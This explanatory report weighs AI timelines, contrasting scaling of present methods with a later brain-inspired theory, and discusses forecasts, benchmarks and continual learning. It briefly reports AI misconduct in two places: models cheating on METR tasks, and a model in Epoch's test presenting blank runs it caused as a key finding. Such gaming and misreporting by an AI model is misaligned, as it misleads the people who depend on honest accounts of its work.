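# AI timelines after 2040 and the prospect of general work bots from brain-inspired theory

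## What is being asked, and what counts as a general work bot

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about when and how machines will become able to do most paid work. On one account, today's methods level off before they produce a machine as versatile as a person. Researchers then develop a new theory of intelligence, perhaps with help from neuroscience, and progress picks up again after 2040. By the 2050s, this leads to general work bots, which are machines that can do most paid jobs, including physical ones, without engineers having to redesign them for each job.

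This report uses "second wave" as a working label for that later round. The term is not established in this sense, and it conflicts with older uses. DARPA (2018), the research agency of the US Defense Department, uses the phrase for the machine learning it helped introduce from the 1990s. In the slides *Powerful But Limited*, Arati Prabhakar, then the agency's director, described that wave as "amazingly effective" but fundamentally limited, and expected a third.

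The forecast comes true only if four conditions all hold:

1. Present methods fall short of general-purpose AI before 2040.
2. Researchers find a new theory early enough for engineers to build on it.
3. The theory comes from the study of brains.
4. Companies build robots on the theory and put them to work by the end of 2059.

If each of the four conditions has a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole path has a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. But general work bots could still arrive if a condition fails. If present methods succeed, the bots may come sooner. If the new theory comes from mathematics or plain engineering, they could still arrive in the 2050s, and only the part about brains would be wrong. The chance of general work bots by 2059 is therefore higher than the chance of getting them by this particular route.

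The timing of the theory is more constrained than it looks. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that even if language models can never become general and the field needs a "new paradigm", as is commonly claimed, it does not follow that general AI is far off. On a rule of thumb that the next advance takes about as long as the time since the last one, a discovery on the scale of the language model is due around 2035, and one on the scale of deep learning around 2042. A discovery in 2035 might well produce its machines before 2040, leaving no second wave in the sense meant here. A discovery in 2042 would leave seventeen years to turn the theory into working robots.

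The year 2040 is partly a convention, though it falls near the point where some forecasters stop making predictions. In *AI in 2040*, a podcast by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, one speaker said that "by 2040, we are at the point where my forecasting fails". The speaker worried that growth might by then be too fast to project, not that it would have stalled. A commenter on the forum post *A Bear Case* expects an earlier turning point, reasoning that each increase in scale costs far more than the last, so growth in scale will slow somewhere around 2028 to 2034. If that is right, then to the extent that progress comes from scale, big advances are more likely before about 2030 than after, and a field still short of its goal in the late 2030s would have to rely more on new ideas than on bigger budgets.

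### What "present methods" are

Present methods all rest on the neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In the simplest version, each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and sends out a signal if the total is high enough. During training, the network processes examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error whenever the output is wrong, so nobody writes rules for the task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with more than 100 independent experts on its writing team, gives the example of an image network whose first layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

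Developers first train a large model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, mostly from the internet. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model, in part by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the others. The reward can come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from checking whether the answer is correct. Finally, they add software that lets the model plan and act with little supervision, which makes it an agent. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power (known in the field as "compute"), data and specialised labour.

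These methods already draw partly on the study of brains, which complicates the third condition. The Nobel Committee's *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* traces them to a 1943 model of how neurons cooperate, by the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are repeatedly active together. A widely used kind of image network descends from a design by Kunihiko Fukushima, who drew on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's research on vision.

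The link to the brain is loose, though. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, then adjusts every weight to reduce it. This method comes from calculus rather than from a discovery about neurons. For this forecast, a brain-inspired theory means an account of how brains learn or act that is precise enough to build a machine from. Under any looser definition, the forecast's condition would have been met since 1943.

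### Desk work, all work, and workers replaced

People who disagree about AI timelines are often predicting different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the US research organisation RAND: when a capability first exists, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. Computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast its effects. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major impact on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Forecasts about work bots also need to distinguish jobs that require a body from jobs that do not.

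AI passes the desk-work threshold when it can do most jobs that need no body as well as skilled people do. These must include the job of an insurance claims handler, who reads files, writes to customers and decides what to pay. In this report, artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that passes this threshold. Other writers define AGI differently, and Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions, ranging from doing "most economically valuable work", the wording of OpenAI's charter, to causing a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

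The choice of definition alone can decide whether the first condition holds. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its model Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, which he considers general even though they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, who used the term long before the companies did, say that today's machines do not qualify. Bach expects a truly intelligent system to learn better than people do from far less reading, and Goertzel finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself. The second-wave forecast is already false by Agüera y Arcas's standard, because present methods have succeeded, but it is still open by Bach's.

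The next threshold is AI that can do all kinds of work, including a plumber's. A plumber enters a house nobody has prepared, finds the leak behind a cupboard, loosens a pipe in a space too small for two hands and explains the bill. A general work bot could do more than plumbing, such as stocking shelves or helping an old person out of bed, and would learn a new job much as a new employee does. Forecasts of AGI often leave unclear whether they include such work. For example, "most economically valuable work" might or might not cover plumbing.

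A hotel cleaner's job illustrates the last threshold. A machine able to clean any hotel room might exist for years while people still clean nearly all of them, because the machine costs too much, breaks down or cannot get insurance. AI has replaced cleaners only when hotels have bought the machines and the jobs have gone. Sarma and colleagues note that when American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across whole sectors lagged the first adoption by two to four decades, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Software can spread that fast, but robots have to be manufactured, so factory electrification looks like the closer comparison for work bots. The fourth condition falls between the plumber and cleaner examples, since it requires general work bots to be in regular paid use by 2059 but does not require most workers to have lost their jobs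 to them.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made much the same distinction in 1960. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", a forecast that later writers usually quote without its context. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts of many old predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, found that Simon went on to discuss economics in the same passage. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in face-to-face service. His prediction about capability failed badly, but he did not predict that human work would end by 1980.

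Whatever the threshold, a careful forecast gives a probability for each year in which that level of AI might arrive, rather than a single date. In this field, a person's "timeline" is this spread of probabilities. The median year is the one by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose someone gives AGI a 25% chance by 2032, 50% by 2048 and 75% by 2090. This person sees a one in four chance of AGI by 2032, so their median of 2048 is not clear support for a second wave. Medians also depend heavily on the question. In one large survey of AI researchers, the answers for "full automation of labor" and "high-level machine intelligence" were 69 years apart.

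### Earlier booms and slumps

The idea that AI advances in waves comes from the field's history. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) starts that history at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. The first researchers relied largely on logic, and some expected quick success. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists that Muehlhauser found, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

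Logic proved too weak to handle the complexity of real problems. A 1966 American report judged machine translation a failure, and after James Lighthill's critical 1973 survey, the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Neural networks had a separate problem. The network Frank Rosenblatt proposed in 1957 had only one layer of adjustable weights, and in 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what such networks cannot do.

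In their best-known example, a unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t. It should fire only when one of the two inputs, x₁ or x₂, is 1 and the other is 0. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. But then their sum also exceeds t, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1, so no choice of weights works.

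Neural networks once hit a proven limit that took researchers seventeen years to remove. An extra layer of units between input and output overcomes it, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with this extra layer. The second-wave view has no better precedent, but the solution did not come from neuroscience. As the Nobel Committee for Physics points out, others had also already applied the same method to related problems.

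By then funding had moved to expert systems, the basis of the 1980s boom. These programs applied hand-written rules taken from human specialists. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. But expert systems were unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered, could not learn, and cost a great deal to maintain. They also tended to automate only a small part of a job. As Senator observes, diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's work, so a diagnostic program did little for doctors. Interest and funding fell from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. At a panel in 1984, senior researchers had warned of an "AI winter", which gave the slumps their name.

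The current boom began in 2012, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, outperformed rival methods in computer vision. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, followed in 2017. Senator puts corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $1 billion in 1985. Senator also describes three ways a boom can end: disillusionment; "realism", a slow deflation that leaves a useful tool; or "explosion", in which the technology meets expectations and changes the world. Believers in a second wave are in effect betting that this boom will end in disillusionment or realism before 2040, and that another will follow.

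Two slumps are weak evidence that AI booms and busts follow a regular pattern, and historians disagree about when the slumps happened. Senator dates the first winter from the mid-1970s to 1980, while Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, calls the decade from 1975 "boomtimes". Muehlhauser also argues that the 1980s boom was about narrow commercial programs and hardly at all about human-level machines. If so, its collapse gives little reason to doubt people who forecast general AI today.

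The idea that the brain would offer a slower route dates back to at least 1963, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that simulating the brain at the level of its neurons had "a long-range future". But he expected nothing spectacular within a decade or two unless neurophysiology produced a breakthrough.

There are now three competing positions. The first is that present methods will reach AGI before 2040. Sarma and colleagues note that leaders of some AI companies have put it only one to four years away. The second-wave position is that those methods will fall short, and that general work bots will come in the 2050s from a new theory, perhaps of the brain. The third is that the change will take decades even if no theory is missing, because machines have to be built, tested, paid for and fitted into workplaces one at a time.

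## The view that present methods will get there before 2040

The people most confident that present methods will reach AGI before 2040 run the companies that build the models. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." A year later Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that if progress stays exponential, AI will beat humans at essentially everything within a few years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in autumn 2024 that AGI was perhaps ten years away, and by June 2026 he was saying "only a few years".

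These executives need investors to believe them, so their confidence is weak evidence. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, makes the case more carefully in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026). The article's author thinks the executives are too optimistic but still puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%.

### Growth that has kept going

The argument starts with the computing power used to train leading models, which has grown more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms also make each unit of computing power go about three times further each year, so "effective" compute grows twelvefold annually. Developers have used this growth to train larger models, teach them to reason, let them think longer about each question, and run them as agents.

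When one of these sources of progress weakened, another took over. In 2024 many people thought that training ever larger models was bringing smaller gains. Developers then used far more reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers, which taught them to reason at length. On a test of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 did little better than guessing in 2023. OpenAI's first reasoning model scored 70% in late 2024, about as well as people with doctorates in the relevant field.

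Steady improvement can also look sudden. If booking a hotel takes an agent 20 steps and it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 12% of bookings (0.9²⁰), which is too few to be useful. At 99% per step, it completes 82%, which is enough to be useful.

80,000 Hours also expects growth in scale to slow around 2030, mainly because of limits on chip production. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced chip-making capacity, and a single company, ASML, makes the machines that new factories need. From 2029, chip output might grow by only 20% a year and chips might improve by 30% a year. Computing power would then grow by roughly 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold recently, and progress that used to take two years would take three to five. The yearly chance of AGI would then fall, unless AI had already begun to speed up AI research.

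Assuming no major pause, the author gives rough odds of 40% for AI with transformative effects within a few years, 30% for a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% for everything else. That last 30% includes a second wave, but also AGI in the late 2030s and slow progress that needs no new theory.

### Predictions of what AI could not do

Believers in present methods also point to their critics' record. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months, GPT-3.5 could say with some consistency what happens to the object, and GPT-4 did so easily. By 2025 LeCun was saying that AGI might be several years away.

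Erdil (2025) points out in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that economists have more than once judged AI's future by what it could do at the time. An influential 2013 study of automation assumed that computers could do only what programmers could write rules for. After deep learning disproved that, a popular book described AI as a cheap source of predictions, and models that write and draw came later. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do had no entry for programming, mathematics or making images.

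Even people who expected fast progress have underestimated it. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours article's author forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models had nearly solved it by September. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes its writer's forecast that models would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time by the end of 2026. Only weeks into the year, models were already estimated to complete tasks of about 12 hours at that rate.

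All this is strong evidence against claims that present methods can never do some particular thing, but weaker evidence about dates. Optimists have also made wrong predictions, though people remember the sceptics' worst ones best. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview with one of the scenario's authors, Lifland says that the lead author's median year for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing, but had moved later by the time they published. LeCun's example is also easier than it looks, because the model only had to describe what happens to the object, which is a different task from clearing the table with a robot.

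Erdil prefers to reason from the brain about tasks that AI cannot yet do at all. A brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person has lived about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, so about 10²⁴ operations should be enough to train a human-level mind. Leading models passed that figure around 2023 but still lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and by early 2025 AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. If success is equally likely at each remaining power of ten, a further thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the 15 to 19 remaining, giving a 16% to 20% chance of finding such an algorithm. Erdil cuts this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but considers the result too low because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

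The answer depends heavily on spreading the odds evenly over powers of ten, which is a convenience and not a finding. The calculation is still interesting here because it grants the second-wave view its main premise, that an algorithm is missing. Erdil just expects large-scale experiment to find it, with no need for a theory first. (He is no champion of early dates, and has elsewhere argued for timelines of several decades.)

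### METR's time horizon

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, relies most on one measurement, which it has called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Lifland says the group's early forecast came from the intuition that models already seemed very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so the main job left was to train them for those.

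The measurement comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a set success rate. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do most of the tasks, and times them. It runs each model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%. This length is the time a human needs, and the model itself usually works several times faster.

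Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces METR's figures for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026. The model's time horizon was about 17.4 hours at 50% success and about 3.1 hours at 80%. Horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days (which METR rounds to seven months) for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

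A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 645 times METR's starting estimate of 3.1 hours, or about 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, models would reach tasks that take a working year in roughly three years, in mid-2029. At seven months per doubling, they would take about five and a half years, until late 2031. METR's range for the starting estimate is 1.6 to 6.7 hours, about one doubling either way, which would shift these dates by only about four to seven months.

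The calculation assumes that the doubling time holds, and that a year-long task differs from an afternoon's work only in length. METR has no tasks close to a year long. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, it timed people on five and estimated the rest. METR also could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

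METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can grade. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work was scored as a whole. Even an eight-hour horizon corresponds to a day's work by a new hire, not by an experienced employee who already knows the project.

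METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting levels. Even a much lower starting level adds relatively few doublings. If models' horizon in some other kind of desk work were 100 times shorter than in software, at about two minutes instead of three hours, they would need 6.6 more doublings than in software, or 16 in all.

| Doubling time | Software tasks of a working year | Same length, in work where models start 100 times lower |
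|---|---|---|
| 4 months | mid-2029 | late 2031 |
| 7 months | late 2031 | late 2035 |
| 18 months | 2040 | 2050 |

If ordinary office work is much harder than coding, that alone therefore adds only a few years, and the date still falls before 2040. A date after 2040 requires a lasting slowdown, or a reason why the trend does not apply to office work at all. The bottom row is also a problem for the second-wave view, because if growth merely slows, capable machines could arrive around 2050 with no new theory. That would be easy to mistake for the second-wave forecast coming true.

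### What models did in 2026

The most striking results came in mathematics. In September OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra, the company's new public model, put it into a form that a computer could check. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He worked with the company's model Claude and guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

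Present methods can now do more than rearrange what people already know, but mathematics suits them unusually well. Software can check whether each step is valid, so a model can practise and search at enormous scale. 80,000 Hours estimates that the models that solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, produced the equivalent of more than a thousand years of human thinking. Few employers have a similar automatic way to check a year's work.

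Another test, the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, measures how quickly a model learns something new. It puts an agent into small, unfamiliar game-like worlds with no instructions, where the agent must work out the goal, learn how the world behaves and plan its moves. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. These results bear directly on sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs, which critics had long considered a weakness of such models. The foundation warns that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

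The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI assembled 240 real projects from the freelance platform Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

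That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, on work that requires a good deal of taste. Part of the July gain came from better agent software, in which a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, against $50 for its rivals. This makes no difference to a buyer, but it means the figures reflect both better models and better ways of running them.

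Two findings in the July report are less encouraging for the trend argument. First, the projects that take people longest were not reliably the hardest for AI, as they are in programming. If this is generally true, time horizons mean little outside software, and the right-hand column of the table above has little support. Second, when AI judges replaced the human ones, they ranked the models about right but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. 80,000 Hours hopes that models can learn work with no checkable answer by having AI grade it, but a grader that lenient would teach them to produce work that clients reject.

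### The claims that AGI has arrived

After Astra's release in September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society noted that neither gave a definition or a test. It compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed, and found that no test is generally accepted and that nobody had yet tried several of them on Astra. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed one of the clearer standards. They listed ten very different tasks and would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

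Two months later, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged the newer Anthropic model "almost" AGI. His standard was an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. He acknowledged that this leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

### A test on real office work

Epoch AI tested how much of its own work AI models could take over. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks of a kind its staff do regularly, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results against the standard it sets for employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. If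 a person had handed in the work, every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected.

Most of the failures came from poor judgement. In a small experiment on other models, Astra gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart too crowded to read.

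*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six newer models, and again none met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a difference that barely shows up in Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, the same weakness the Remote Labor Index found in AI judges.

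"None on any task" makes the models look less capable than they are. Epoch had already dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and its staff now partly automate that step. If the easiest task is removed whenever a model masters it, the score will tend to stay at zero until quite late. The best average also rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds. Still, these are short tasks in a small office that knows AI well, and no model could take over any of them unsupervised.

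### Physical work, research judgement and lasting learning

None of these tests involves physical work, and the freelance projects are remote by design. A model that passed every one of them would meet the desk-work threshold without showing that it could do a physical job such as fixing a leak. People who believe in present methods mostly expect robots to follow once AI can do robotics research, which is more a prediction about research than an extrapolation from any trend described here.

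Research judgement therefore matters more to the argument than its share of office work suggests. If coding is half of an engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55% of the time it took before, so it is less than twice as fast. The other half is largely deciding what to build or test and noticing when a result is wrong, and the models did these tasks badly at Epoch.

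Continual learning, meaning lasting learning from new experience during use, is the gap closest to a missing theory. A new employee gains experience over months, but a present-day model's weights stay fixed while it works, and it depends on notes and the text that fits in its context window. Keeping its reasoning within a single game raised a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%, but the test did not require it to remember the game a month later. 80,000 Hours thinks that larger models with longer working memories may get far enough, and that researchers will probably find at least one new source of progress by 2030. It also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for the opposite view, that AI will not learn most jobs until someone makes a bigger breakthrough.

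## The view that general-purpose AI needs a new theory

Like Patel, many researchers are waiting for a bigger breakthrough. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 researchers, 76% of whom doubted that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI.

The survey predates the 2026 results in mathematics, freelance work and unfamiliar games. It also asked only about scaling. A researcher could doubt that larger models would be enough and still expect other present methods, such as reinforcement learning and better agents, to produce general-purpose AI. The 76% therefore did not necessarily all think a new theory was needed.

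People who think general-purpose AI needs a new theory disagree about what that theory would have to explain, so a result that refutes one of their arguments may not refute the others.

### Learning that lasts

A language model can keep track of new facts while it works, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks this falls far short of what people do. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), his examples of real learners are the human brain and AlphaZero, a program that improved by playing games against itself. Each has a way to choose its next action and a way to change itself permanently so that later actions are better. Such a learner can start from nothing, become an expert and discover things that nobody has shown it.

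Byrnes then imagines training a language-model-style network on a million rounds of another program's practice as that program learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error. The network learns to predict the program's next move. Its developers then fix its weights, as they do with a language model before people use it. To imitate the program's improvement, the network would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, what the program does by changing its own weights over millions of steps. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible computer program would eventually find the right learning algorithm, but a real network can only settle on whichever of its own possible settings comes closest.

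The same goes for imitating people. Byrnes thinks a model can imitate Joe well as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an introductory mathematics course, but cannot imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to years spent building a field absent from the training data.

If this is right, lasting learning has to come from an algorithm that someone designs and runs. This doesn't establish that a new theory is needed, as Byrnes acknowledges. He warns readers not to conclude that language models cannot reach superintelligence, and he leaves open whether a program that repeatedly gathers data and retrains the model would work. But he expects a qualitatively different next generation of "brainlike" AI, which he described in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*. The interviewer had arranged the conversation after being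 surprised by how capable Anthropic's coding agent had become.

Byrnes also proposes testing his view by giving a model a giant textbook on a new science, unlike anything in its training data, without updating its weights. He says the model would "absolutely not" be able to understand, criticise and extend the field, so a model that did would refute him. The test is awkward to run because somebody would first have to invent the science.

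Others think workarounds will be enough. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a model that can hold a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in its context window. If a task takes up half of that, the other half is free for notes. Ten tasks a day at 1,000 tokens of notes each would fill that space in 50 days. By then the company may have released a better model, which inherits the notes, compresses them and continues the work. But Byrnes argues that no set of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert.

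Byrnes is probably right about the expert, but most jobs require less. An insurance claims handler has to learn the company's rules, its systems and its customers' habits, but does not have to found a science. Inherited notes might be enough for much of that, and AI could then pass the desk-work threshold even if his argument holds.

AI companies have been optimistic about this gap. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that it is a major obstacle. With a few weeks of 2026 left, models still have fixed weights and rely on notes, so Douglas's prediction will probably fail unless good notes count as a satisfying solution.

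Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to the source of the training data as well as the fixed weights. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They set out their "big world hypothesis" in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. The hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always an approximation and needs constant updating. Human text cannot supply the updates, because it records other people's experience rather than the agent's own. Sutton and Javed also call training on synthetic data, which computers generate, "a big mistake".

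Sutton and the AI companies disagree less than this suggests. The companies' models already learn from the results of their actions during reinforcement learning, though mostly on practice tasks and only before release. Sutton credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable" with ideas he already has. If he is right, much of the missing theory already exists, but somebody has to make it work at scale. The strongest evidence against Sutton's view would be a model with fixed weights that kept up with its human colleagues for years in a changing job.

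### Where ideas come from

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, distinguishes copying an idea from arriving at it oneself, even if others have had it before. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with the researcher Abram Demski, he calls the latter having an idea "originarily". Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it. Benson-Tilsen argues that language models get the idea along with the words, and that people who ask whether AGI is near are asking about the ability to arrive at ideas.

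The argument for a missing theory is then that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found in a long and very rich search, and people have found only a few of them. In Benson-Tilsen's view, finding the rest depends on a small number of original thinkers, and often on one insight coming before the next. Money does not help much with either. It has brought many more researchers into AI, but a lot of them work on variations of the same ideas.

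This directly challenges calculations like Erdil's, which spread the chance of success over powers of ten in computing power. They work only if every necessary input is growing, and Benson-Tilsen thinks original thought about intelligence has grown rather little.

Demski, who gave roughly even odds of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029, first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if language models stopped improving at the human level, given that they wrote like elementary-school pupils in 2018, high-school pupils in 2020 and graduate students in 2024. Benson-Tilsen replied that stopping there would be no coincidence, because humans wrote nearly all their training data. Demski accepted that this defeats the argument as stated.

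But Demski thinks that developers keep finding ways to raise the limit on what models can do. A model that only predicts text can at best match what people write in large amounts. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on problems with checkable answers lets the model go further. Demski can imagine later methods producing everything that follows from existing knowledge, and then everything that can be inferred from patterns in it. In one experiment, models that had seen only the inputs and outputs of a piece of code could sometimes write out the code.

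Someone at an earlier live debate between the two compared this to whack-a-mole. Demski can suggest a fix for each weakness that Benson-Tilsen names, but there will be others that nobody has named yet. Demski replies that developers can fail any number of times and try again, and that they only need to make models good enough to take over the research, not fix every weakness.

Benson-Tilsen offered three pieces of evidence that current AI systems lack what a strong mind needs: they do badly on truly novel tasks, they need far more data than people do, and they achieve much less than a person with the same knowledge would. Demski agreed that they have these weaknesses but doubted that the weaknesses were fundamental, partly because networks in a research competition had reached the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, after training on about as much language as a person learns from.

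The evidence on novelty and on data looks weaker now. Demski complained that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it usually assumed what it was supposed to prove, and that newer versions only hid the mistake better. That no longer fairly describes the best models. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 quickly, which counts against the point about data, although it had already trained on far more text than anyone could read.

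The third piece has held up better. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have more knowledge than anyone at Epoch AI, yet neither met the staff standard on any task in November. People with that much knowledge very rarely have such poor judgement.

### Text and the physical world

Yann LeCun argues that language models learn from the wrong material, and his new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to pursue an alternative. At Brown University in April, he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said in July that such models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but will not lead to real intelligence.

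LeCun often argues that text alone will never produce human-level AI by comparing the public text on the internet with what a young child has seen. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported his calculation again on November 30. The text comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, or a little under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes of visual data. LeCun rounds both figures to 100 terabytes.

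The numbers are weaker evidence than he suggests, because the child and the model take in about the same amount of data. His argument therefore has to rest on the kind of data. Much visual data is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth develop general intelligence without any of it. "Text alone" is also a poor description of today's leading models, which learn from pictures and sound too.

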